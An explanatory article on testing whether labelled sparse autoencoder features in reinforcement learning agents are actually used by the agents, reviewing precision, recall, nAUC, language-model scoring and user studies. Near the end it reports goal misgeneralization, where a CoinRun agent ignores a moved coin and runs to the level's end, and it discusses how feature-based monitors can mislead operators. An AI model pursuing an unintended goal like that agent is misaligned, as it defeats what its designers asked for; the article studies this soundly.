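# Whether Human-Label Metrics Can Validate Sparse Features in Reinforcement Learning Agents

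## What does it mean to find a labelled feature in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network plays a game or moves a robot, receives a numerical reward for some of what happens, and gradually changes to collect more reward. Researchers don't write the rules the trained network follows and can't simply read them off its weights. Interpretability researchers therefore look for smaller pieces of the network's internal activity that a person can name. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits that activity into many "features", most of them inactive at any given moment. A researcher looks at when a feature is active and labels it, for example, "target square" or "about to move left".

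Some of these labels fit very closely. The agent may work out its move using something like the idea of a target square, but a close fit doesn't establish this. The reason lies in what an agent is and what an SAE does.

### The agent and the states it visits

Here, an agent is a trained network that receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Its policy is the function from observations (and sometimes memory) to actions. The policy is often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A rollout is one recorded run of the agent in its environment.

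Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so training works with the return, the sum of all later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the average return it can expect if it first takes action a. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate Q directly from the screen of an Atari game. Such a network is called a Q-network. It takes recent frames as input and outputs one number for each legal action. Apart from some deliberate random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest number, and this rule serves as its policy, so the network contains no separate one.

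An agent's actions affect which inputs it receives next, whereas an image classifier receives the same photographs whatever it answers. In a simple example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left looks like the best action, most of the data come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if moving right then looks best, the data switch too. Actions also affect later inputs for agents that learn by copying demonstrations. These include most vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this dependence breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

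People who label an agent's features work with data in which facts about the scene are correlated with facts about the action. If an agent tends to move left, for example, "the player is on the left of the screen" and "the agent is about to move left" will often be true at the same time in its rollouts.

### Activations, channels and superposition

As an observation passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, written x. If the layer has d neurons, x is a point in d-dimensional space. In a convolutional layer, the kind that most game-playing agents use to process images, the numbers form several parallel grids called channels. The first layer of the Atari network above slides 16 small filters over the screen, which gives 16 channels of 20 by 20 numbers each. Position in the grid corresponds roughly to position on the screen. Channels are part of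 the agent's own architecture, and they sometimes have a readable meaning without any further tool. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe such channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. In these channels, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will later be pushed in the channel's direction.

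Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of having a single meaning. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d directions at right angles, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active property looks like a faint activation of several others. The layer can tolerate this interference when each property is rarely present, because few are active at once.

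The word "feature" is used in two ways that are easy to confuse. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively prefer the third, and are wary of requiring that humans understand a feature because a network could discover something useful that no person has a concept for yet. In the SAE literature, though, "feature" usually means an entry in the SAE's output. Confusing the two can lead a writer who says "we found the agent's target feature" to assume what they were supposed to show. From here on, "feature" means an entry in an SAE's code together with its direction in activation space. Such a feature is only a candidate for something the agent uses until it has been tested.

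### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew out of sparse dictionary learning, an older method for describing data as combinations of a few building blocks. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used them in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* to separate the features superposed in language-model activations. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* presents the first use of SAEs on an Atari Q-network.

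An SAE is a second, separate network. Researchers first run the agent and record the activations of one layer, then train the SAE to rebuild those recordings. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z with m entries, usually many more than the d neurons of the layer:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up directions, each weighted by its entry in the code:

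x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Feature number i is the entry zᵢ with its direction dᵢ, and the feature is active when zᵢ is above zero. Training then makes the following loss small over all the recorded activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second part penalises large codes, and λ sets how heavily. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features, but *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that a count gives no gradient for training to follow, so the loss uses the sum of the code's entries instead. Implementations commonly fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the code small and the directions long,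 without changing the reconstruction.

The other common way to get sparsity is the top-k rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled it up for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies it to a robot policy, using 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at a time.

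A very small example is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Leave the offset b at zero. On some frame the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The decoder can rebuild this exactly as 2·d₃, and it can also rebuild it exactly as 1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂. Reconstruction error can't separate the two codes, since it is zero for both. The penalty can: it comes to 2λ for the first code and 2.8λ for the second. Under a top-k rule with k = 1 only d₃ gives an exact answer, because the best that d₂ can do alone is 1.6·d₂, which leaves a squared error of 1.44. Either way, training pushes towards a code in which d₃ is active and the other two are silent. (The penalty also has a side effect. With λ = 0.2 the loss is lowest when the entry for d₃ is 1.9 rather than 2, so the rebuilt activation comes out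 slightly too small. Top-k avoids this.)

Suppose two agents produce this same activation. Agent A moves right whenever the first neuron is above 1. Agent B moves right whenever the activation's component along d₃, which is 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second, is above 1.5. On this frame both move right, A because 1.2 is above 1 and B because 2 is above 1.5. An SAE trained on the same recorded activations would be the same for both agents, because its loss has no term for anything after the layer. A researcher would give d₃ the same label in both, with the same degree of fit, even though only B computes its action from d₃.

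Telling A and B apart requires changing the activations. Setting the second neuron to zero gives (1.2, 0), and A still moves right but B does not, because its sum has dropped to 0.72. The choice of change also matters. Removing 2·d₃ instead leaves (0, 0), and both agents stop moving right, even though A never used d₃ as such.

The hope behind SAEs is that this mismatch is uncommon. Cunningham and colleagues start from the assumption that each activation really is a sparse combination of unknown directions belonging to the network, and aim for a dictionary that contains a close match for each of them. If the assumption holds and training goes well, sparsity is a good guide. The difficulty is that a low loss doesn't confirm the assumption. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could rebuild every activation perfectly by scattering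 directions densely through the whole space, and it would reveal no structure at all. (Whether two SAEs trained on the same layer even find the same directions is a further problem.)

### Description, prediction and use

"We found a feature for the target square" can therefore mean at least three things, each asking for more than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a label is a description, meaning that the feature is active when the label is true and inactive when it is false. To check this, a researcher needs recorded activations and a record of where the target was. Most published labels begin as descriptions of what the moments of strongest activity have in common, written by a person or a language model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calls this kind of interpretation correlational. The paper is about language models, but its distinction between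 the encoder and decoder sides of a feature also applies to agents. The encoder determines from the activation when the feature turns on. The decoder determines what the feature adds to the activation, and so to the layers that follow. A label based on when a feature is active describes only the encoder side.

Prediction is a stronger claim than description. It means that an observer can use the feature's activity to forecast what the agent will do next, on rollouts that were not used to choose the feature. This links the feature to behaviour, which description need not do, but the agent may still choose its action using other information that happens to correlate with the feature. In agent A above, d₃ could be an excellent predictor of moving right for as long as the two neurons rise and fall together.

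The strongest claim is that the agent uses the feature to produce its action. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of SAE work on language. A feature can predict the sentiment of a text, or be used to steer it, without being what the model relies on to judge sentiment, and each of these claims needs its own test. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's name as evidence only that the feature is on when the concept is true. For names that concern decisions, they also test steering by holding the feature at a high value while the robot runs and checking whether the arm moves as expected from the name.

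Only the claim of use makes a feature a unit of computation. The working definition of such a unit is a variable through which the agent produces its actions, so that changing it changes behaviour as its description predicts. Both halves of the definition are needed. Deleting d₃ stops Agent A from moving right, so a change in behaviour alone is too weak a criterion. A feature can also affect the network's outputs without affecting what the agent does. In a Q-network, a feature that tracks how well the game is going might add the same amount to every action's value. The largest value would stay the largest, so the agent would act as it would have anyway. Such a feature might deserve the label "high value", but not "decides to go left".

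The definition also doesn't require the unit to match a concept people already have. An agent could compute with something no one has a word for, and a search that starts from a list of human labels would miss it.

### Why monitoring and editing depend on the difference

How much of this a person needs depends on what they want to do with the feature. For an engineer who only wants an alarm that goes off before a robot fails, prediction is enough, provided that the correlation holds in the conditions where the robot will work. But the engineer is most likely to need the alarm in unfamiliar conditions, where properties that used to occur together may no longer do so.

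A labelled feature can help explain an agent's failure only if the policy acts through that feature. Ahmed and colleagues describe a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. Someone watching the robot can't tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too early, and the two faults need different repairs. Named features could show which fault occurred. But if the feature named "gripper closing next" accompanies the decision without influencing it, an engineer who relies on it to diagnose an early closing decision may look in the wrong part of the system.

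Editing a feature has the intended effect only if the agent uses that feature. DuPlessie gives the example of changing a game-playing agent so that it no longer seeks power-ups when in danger. Turning down a feature that accurately describes "power-up nearby" will do nothing if later layers don't use that feature's direction. If the direction overlaps with others that they do use, as superposition makes likely, the edit will change something else. Running the edited agent tends to reveal such errors, but they can go unnoticed for much longer when the feature is used for monitoring. For example, a warehouse robot might have a feature that is active whenever a person stands in its path. An operator who sees the feature activate could reasonably believe that the robot is taking the person into account, even if the robot's choice of next movement doesn't depend on that feature.

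## How are human labels turned into scores for features?

A label such as "target square" begins as somebody's impression of a handful of frames. To claim that one feature fits its label better than another, or that an SAE has found many good features, researchers need a label score, which is any number that measures how well a feature's activity matches its label. Researchers who study agents have judged this match by having a person look at frames, counting how often the feature's activity agrees with known facts about each decision, having a language model guess when the feature is active, and asking people to predict something with the label's help.

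### Ratings by inspection

The simplest method is to look at frames, and DuPlessie used it on the Ms. Pacman Q-network, a small network with under 880,000 parameters. After training the network for 20,000 games, DuPlessie ran it for 20,000 more and trained an SAE on the activations of its 512-neuron last hidden layer. The SAE has 2,048 features, and a top-k rule leaves 50 of them active on each frame.

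In a sample of 1,000 games, about 80% of the features never became active. Researchers call such features dead, although a few may respond to situations that didn't come up in the sample. Roughly 400 live features remain, and 50 are active on every frame, so the average live feature is active in about 12% of frames. DuPlessie regards features that are active in more than 10% of frames as unlikely to be interpretable. A few features that are active very often may be raising the average, and many others are sparser. The paper calls "many" features interpretable but gives no count, and it describes two in detail, features 55 and 1410.

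The rating had two parts. DuPlessie looked for something recognisable that a feature's active frames had in common, and then checked whether the feature's effect on the agent's choice made sense in those frames. The effect is usually hard to work out because it passes through later layers. Here only the output layer is left, and it computes each action's value as a weighted sum of the 512 activations:

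Q(a) = uₐ · x + bₐ

The list uₐ holds the weights for action a, and bₐ is an offset. Putting the SAE's reconstruction in place of x splits this sum up by feature. Feature i contributes

zᵢ (uₐ · dᵢ)

to the value of action a. Every feature therefore comes with nine fixed numbers, one for each joystick position, and its activity only scales them.

Feature 55 is on in 1.05% of frames, consistently when the player is travelling left along the bottom of the screen. Its nine numbers favour going up or continuing left, and count against turning round. DuPlessie finds this sensible, since turning back is almost never useful in Ms. Pacman. The match with the frames is convincing, but the match with the actions is looser than it looks, because pushing the joystick down also counts as sensible, since at the bottom of the screen it just keeps the player moving straight on. Up, left and down would all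 have passed, so the feature could only have failed by favouring right.

The weights also don't measure how often feature 55 changes the agent's move. About 49 other features add to the action scores on the same frame, and feature 55 changes the chosen action only if its contribution is larger than the gap between the two best actions. Measuring this requires changing the feature while the agent plays, and DuPlessie reports no such test.

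Feature 1410 is on in 2.39% of frames, and only when the player is losing its last life, wherever on the screen that happens. It pushes the joystick up and to the right, which has no effect because the game is then playing a death animation and ignores the joystick. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept of losing the last life even though this did not benefit it in training.

Feature 1410 may simply be detecting the death animation, which is visually distinctive. The network has no memory and receives only the current frame, so whatever activates the feature must be visible in that frame. If the feature stays off when the player loses an earlier life, as DuPlessie's description implies, it must also depend on something else in the frame, such as the display of spare lives. The visual description "dying character, no spares showing" would then fit these frames as well as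 the label "losing the last life", which suggests that the feature represents more than what is on the screen.

The feature probably also helped the network in training. After the last death, the future reward that a Q-network has to predict is zero whatever the joystick does, so a network that detects those frames predicts it more accurately. Q-learning also builds the training target for each frame partly from the prediction for the next one, so predictions for the frames just before the death improve too. If this is why the feature exists, it should lower all nine action values together. DuPlessie gives only the direction of the push, which isn't enough to tell whether it does.

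More controlled images could distinguish between some of these interpretations. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from image models to human-annotated concepts. They then built pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matched feature responded to the change. For Ms. Pacman, a suitable pair would show the same death animation with and without a spare life on the display.

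A follow-up, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), compared SAEs from 24 Ms. Pacman networks. The SAEs contained fewer interpretable features and more dead ones than earlier work on language models had suggested. Those from the best-playing networks consistently had about 400 to 550 live features. Networks whose SAEs had fewer than a certain number of dead features played worse, though the fitted relationship explains only a third of the variation. DuPlessie leaves the reason open. The game may need only about 400 features, the SAEs may generalise badly, or the networks may hardly use superposition and so be unable to hold many more features than their 512 neurons. The last possibility would complicate the inspection results, because the individual neurons might then have been nearly as readable as the features. Neither study reports rating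 the neurons for comparison.

### Precision and recall against concept labels

In a game with simple rules, an experimenter can know exactly what is true at every decision and can replace human judgement with a count. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The board starts with nine objects, which the agent sorts into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to one of two rules, which the agent never sees. One rule sends circles, stars, squares and triangles to buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other sends them to buckets 1, 3, 0 and 2. No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so a single move is enough to tell them apart. The trained agent, a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), often tries one mapping and switches to the other if the game rejects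 the move.

The agent first chooses the coordinates of an object and then a bucket for it. Tan and colleagues recorded the network's activations at these choices, trained an SAE on them, and labelled held-out decisions with eight concepts (the four shapes and four buckets the agent might choose).

Precision is the share of a feature's active moments at which the concept is true:

Precision(j, c) = P(c is true | zⱼ > 0)

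Recall is the share of the concept's true moments at which the feature is active:

Recall(j, c) = P(zⱼ > 0 | c is true)

Either is easy to push up alone. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1, and a feature that comes on once, at the right moment, has a precision of 1. Many studies therefore combine the two into the F1 score, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

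All three numbers depend only on whether a feature is on or off. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) also depends on how strongly the feature is active. It is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen positive example than on a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A feature unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5.

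Tan and colleagues compute precision for single features but recall for groups. For each concept, they collect all the features whose precision is at least some threshold τ. A decision counts as covered if one or more of the collected features is active:

Recall(c, τ) = P(at least one collected feature is active | c is true)

They then average this recall over all thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98:

nAUC(c) = (1 / 0.68) × ∫ Recall(c, τ) dτ, from τ = 0.30 to τ = 0.98

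nAUC stands for normalised area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the threshold, so nAUC isn't a rescaled version of the AUC above. The results below are from 10,000 held-out samples.

| Concepts | nAUC | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

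The bucket row looks contradictory. Every feature in a bucket's group has a precision of at least 0.8, and the group covers every decision for that bucket. But when at least one of these features is active, the agent is choosing that bucket only about half the time.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 decisions, 25 go to bucket 2. Six features are each active on 20 of those 25 and on 4 of the other decisions, so each has a precision of 20/24, or 0.83, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.82. Suppose the features miss different positives and make different mistakes. Together they cover all 25 positives, so the group's recall is 1. But they also cover 6 × 4 = 24 negatives, so the group's precision falls to 25/49, or 0.51, because the correct detections overlap while the errors don't. The nAUC doesn't reflect this loss of precision. Recall stays at 1 for every threshold up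 to 0.83 and drops to 0 above it, which gives an nAUC of 0.78. The nAUC would be the same if all six features made the same four mistakes.

Buckets score higher than shapes on nAUC but lower on group precision. A group that was always active would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's base rate, which is about 0.25 if the agent uses the four buckets equally often. So a precision of 0.513 is about twice what an uninformative group would get.

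The SAE's nAUC of 1.000 means that features with a precision of 0.98 or more already cover practically every bucket decision. So the group's precision would probably be much higher at a stricter threshold, but the paper reports it only at 0.8.

High precision means less, though, when a feature is rarely active. The paper describes a feature numbered 8720, so the SAE has more than 8,700 features for activations of just 256 numbers. A feature that is active in only one of the 10,000 samples has a precision of 1 for whichever bucket the agent chose at that moment. With enough features like this, recall would reach 1 even if none of them represented a bucket in general. Tan and colleagues mention no minimum number of activations, and they don't describe choosing the features on one set of decisions and scoring them on another. It is hard to tell how much this affects their table.

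The way they trained the SAE also favours labels about actions. Its loss has a third term in addition to the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(z₁ + … + zₘ) + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the agent's list of action logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities for its moves, and G is a linear layer trained to predict them from the SAE's code. Adding this term makes sense because it pushes the SAE, to some extent, to separate information that later layers use from information they don't. But the chosen bucket is part of the action that the logits determine, so if the SAE's features match buckets, that is partly a result of training it to predict actions. G is also separate from the agent's own output layer, so it can use any feature that predicts the logits, whether or not the agent computes them that way.

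Bucket labels would have been easy to match anyway. The agent computes its choice of bucket from its internal state, so that state must contain information about the bucket, however the agent arrived at the choice. A feature for the hidden rule would be much more informative, because the agent has to infer the rule from its history of accepted and rejected moves, but the rule is not among the eight scored concepts.

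The evidence about the rule comes instead from examples. One feature is active at the start of episodes in which the agent sends circles to bucket 1, and these moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing. Feature 8720 is active when the agent sends squares to bucket 2, which requires the other rule, and those moves are consistently correct. The two features look like "trying the first hypothesis" and "acting on the second", but they could also be just "circle to bucket 1, early on" and "square to bucket 2", since the agent mostly makes the second move when it has reason to think it correct. Both descriptions are based on profiles of only the 64 decisions on which each feature was most active.

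Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can hide redundancy, and they limit their strongest conclusion to this two-rule game. They report no intervention and no comparison with random features. The scores therefore support the claim that the chosen shapes and buckets can be recovered from the SAE's features, but do not yet show whether the agent uses those features to make its choices.

### Explanations written and scored by language models

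Counting matches with concept labels only works for concepts that somebody has listed in advance. Most of the thousands of features match nothing on any list, so researchers often have a language model write the labels and score them. They developed and tested this procedure almost entirely on SAEs for language models, so the evidence on how well it works comes from text rather than from games or robots.

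Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model on a large body of text and record where each feature is active. They show one language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating words marked. The explainer writes a one-sentence explanation of the feature. They then give another language model, the scorer, this explanation and other passages, only some of which activate the feature.

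In detection scoring, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some words are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones where the feature is active. In simulation, which is older and takes more compute, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. An explanation that names the right words but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

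A detection score can simply be the share of correct answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the version used in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs:

Score = (number of passages judged correctly) / (number of passages)

If nine in ten passages are inactive, a scorer that always answers "inactive" has an accuracy of 0.9. Test sets with equal numbers of active and inactive passages avoid this problem. Balanced accuracy also avoids it by averaging the share of correct answers on active passages with the share on inactive ones.

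Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive examples can overstate an explanation's precision when a feature is rarely active. This matters for agents because their interesting situations are often rare. Suppose an explanation lets the scorer recognise 80% of the active examples and wrongly accept 5% of the inactive ones. Its precision on a half-and-half test set is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. In actual play, a feature like number 55 is on in about 1% of frames. The same explanation would have a precision of 0.008/0.0575, or 0.14, across all frames, so the feature would be off in about six out of seven frames that fit the label.

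The choice of examples also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from a feature's strongest activations are concise and specific but fail on weaker activations, which make up the majority. Descriptions of agents' features are often based on the strongest activations too, as in the 64-decision profiles of the Hidden Rules study.

A scorer can also do well without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The software had cut most activating passages so that the word that activated the feature most strongly was in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. The runs didn't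 store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks on inactive passages had been placed at random, the rule would have reached 0.880.

The scorers may not have taken the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-word cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The cue is also absent from plain detection, where no words are marked. But a high fuzzing score alone can't show that the explanation is good, and Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score possible without the explanation. Someone adapting these methods to a game would need to look for equivalent cues. For instance, if a feature's active frames all come from late in an episode, a rule that checks only the game's score display could identify them without any understanding of the feature.

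Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well each of 81 explanations fitted passages that activate the feature. They compared these ratings with the automated scores using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

People and models agree more when they do exactly the same task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the written explanation with an intruder test, in which the judge sees five passages and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature. Human judges (the researchers themselves) were right 65% of the time on 56 features, against 20% for guessing, and a language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.85. Detection scores correlated with the human intruder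 scores at only 0.50. So two reasonable measures of interpretability can rank the same features quite differently.

A language model and human raters can agree on most single answers and still give features different scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the automated scoring task on 30 features. The language model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. This can happen when most passages are easy, because the ranking of features then depends on the few hard passages.

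Human experts can also take the scorer's place. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their pooled answers had an AUC of 0.92 and were right on 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms (precision 1, recall 0.8). The features came from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result is better evidence about high-scoring features than about typical ones.

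Some studies only ask people how plausible a feature's explanation seems. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged the explanations of 40 features this way without seeing the automated scores. One annotator's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated ones for 38 features, and the other's matched for 37. But people can agree that a false explanation is plausible.

This evidence supports using a language model as a cheap substitute for a human rater, at least for text. It doesn't show that a feature's description explains how the model uses the feature, because the human raters were mostly judging when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues changed features while the model wrote and measured how explainable the effects were. This measure had a slightly negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One of their features makes the model produce words related to reputation, although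 the passages that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, so anyone who kept only features with good label scores might have discarded it.

### Do labels help people predict anything?

An accurate label can still be unhelpful to its reader. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and break them. They trained the agent, a large language model called Qwen3-235B, by reinforcement learning and wanted to know how its behaviour changed over the 25 steps of training.

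They fed transcripts of the agent's games to another language model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied an existing SAE with about 262,000 features to that model's activations, not the agent's. The features therefore describe the agent's text as Gemma processes it. They may be excellent descriptions, but no score could show that the Diplomacy agent computes with them.

Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity in the agent's own messages rose or fell during training. A language model explained these features and grouped related ones. Each feature or group then became a hypothesis, such as "the agent increasingly adopts a Napoleonic persona" for an agent playing France. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts directly and proposed hypotheses without using an SAE.

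In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They scored each hypothesis 1 or 0 on whether it was helpful, and 1 or 0 on whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples. In a separate automated test, language-model judges had to identify which of two short samples of the agent's output came from early in training and which came from late, with and without the hypothesis as a hint.

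| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Hypotheses that significantly helped the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no SAE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |

The summaries helped the judges least, although the experts liked them best. Part of the reason may be that the samples were only 250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which makes it hard to check a claim about strategy over a whole game. Even so, the experts' opinion of whether a hypothesis was helpful was a poor guide to whether it helped with this task.

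In the second user study, 32 volunteers did the early-or-late task. Each judged the same five pairs of samples twice, first without a hint and then with one. Hints from groups of SAE features improved accuracy for 7 of 12 hypotheses and reduced it for the other 5. Hints from the summaries improved accuracy for 1 of 6 hypotheses. Accuracy reached 100% with the best hint, which was about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", and fell to zero with the worst, a summary hypothesis that the agent struggles less with its tools as training goes on.

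These figures are rough. The study collected 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, so each accuracy rests on about 15 answers at most, and the individual rankings could easily change in a larger study. Yan and colleagues define the improvement as a comparison on identical pairs, but the published figures all fit a single baseline of 48%, close to guessing. The finding that some hints mislead people is more believable because it has a clear explanation. The hint about foreign languages raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 percentage points and lowered the volunteers' by 28. Several of the pairs shown to the volunteers contained no foreign language at all, so a hint that was correct about training in general could not help them judge those pairs.

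The researchers also wrote ten of the hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained copy of the agent. Its average game score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 for ten games with the instructions and ten without. If the published spreads are standard deviations, ten games each would give a t-statistic of about 2.1 instead of the reported 2.9, and a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Either way, the experiment tests the effect of giving an agent written advice, so it does not show whether the trained agent had improved by following the same advice.

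The features worked best as an early warning. One of two training runs stalled, but its rewards looked the same as the successful run's until step 9. From step 6, a simple classifier using 20 features could identify which run a game came from, with an AUC of at least 0.8. Most of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The agent had learned to use the tool only in the successful run. With only two runs, any consistent difference between them would have separated them, so the AUC is weak evidence of how well such a warning would work on a third. But the researchers learned from the label what had gone wrong and could check it in the transcripts, even though the feature belonged to a different network from the one they were training.

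## Why might an agent not use a feature that fits its label?

A feature can have an excellent label score even if the agent never uses it. This can happen because of how the network passes information along or how researchers collect and search their data.

### One situation can drive both the feature and the action

Suppose a maze-playing agent usually moves right when a ghost appears on its left, and one of its features is active when the ghost is there. Two arrangements inside the network would produce the same record. In the first, later layers read the feature and respond to it:

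ghost → feature → move right

In the second, later layers get their information about the ghost from another part of the activation and ignore the feature:

feature ← ghost → move right

The ghost is then a common cause of the feature and the move. In an invented example, the ghost is on the left in 20% of frames. In those frames, the feature is active 95% of the time and the agent moves right 90% of the time. In the other frames, the rates are 1% and 20%. The agent therefore moves right in 87% of the frames where the feature is active and in 21% of the frames where it isn't. The label "about to move right" has a precision of 0.87, even though switching the feature off permanently would not change any of the agent's moves.

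Researchers usually deal with a common cause by holding it fixed. A researcher could take only the frames with a ghost on the left and compare those where the feature is on with those where it's off. Under the second arrangement, the agent would move right in 90% of both groups. This check is useful, but it can't show for certain which arrangement holds. The network computes the feature from the observation (and sometimes memory), so two frames with different feature values must also differ in observation or memory, and that difference might affect the move too. To tell the two arrangements apart, the researcher has to change the feature without changing the input.

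This problem especially affects labels that name an action, such as those for which Tan and colleagues report near-perfect bucket scores in the Hidden Rules agent, but it also affects labels that concern success or failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* analyses 500 rollouts of OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, on ten simulated household tasks. For each feature, the researchers took the 30 rollouts in which it was most strongly active and counted the successes. For feature 480, only one of the 30 succeeded. In the recordings, this feature is high when the robot stays nearly still close to the object it should be moving.

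A stuck robot will probably fail whatever its features are doing, and its camera sees a distinctive, unchanging image. The SAE was trained on activations from the policy's first layer, averaged over the image, which are still close to the camera input. Being stuck could therefore easily both activate the feature and cause the failure. The researchers describe such features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

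### Labels that are always true together

Researchers may be unable to tell from ordinary rollouts even what a feature detects. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program can generate practically unlimited levels, but the coin is always at the end, so "coin in view" and "end of level in view" are true on nearly the same frames. A feature that fits one label fits the other almost equally well, and testing it on another million ordinary levels wouldn't show which one it detects.

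In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It often picked up the coin on the way, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may simply come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

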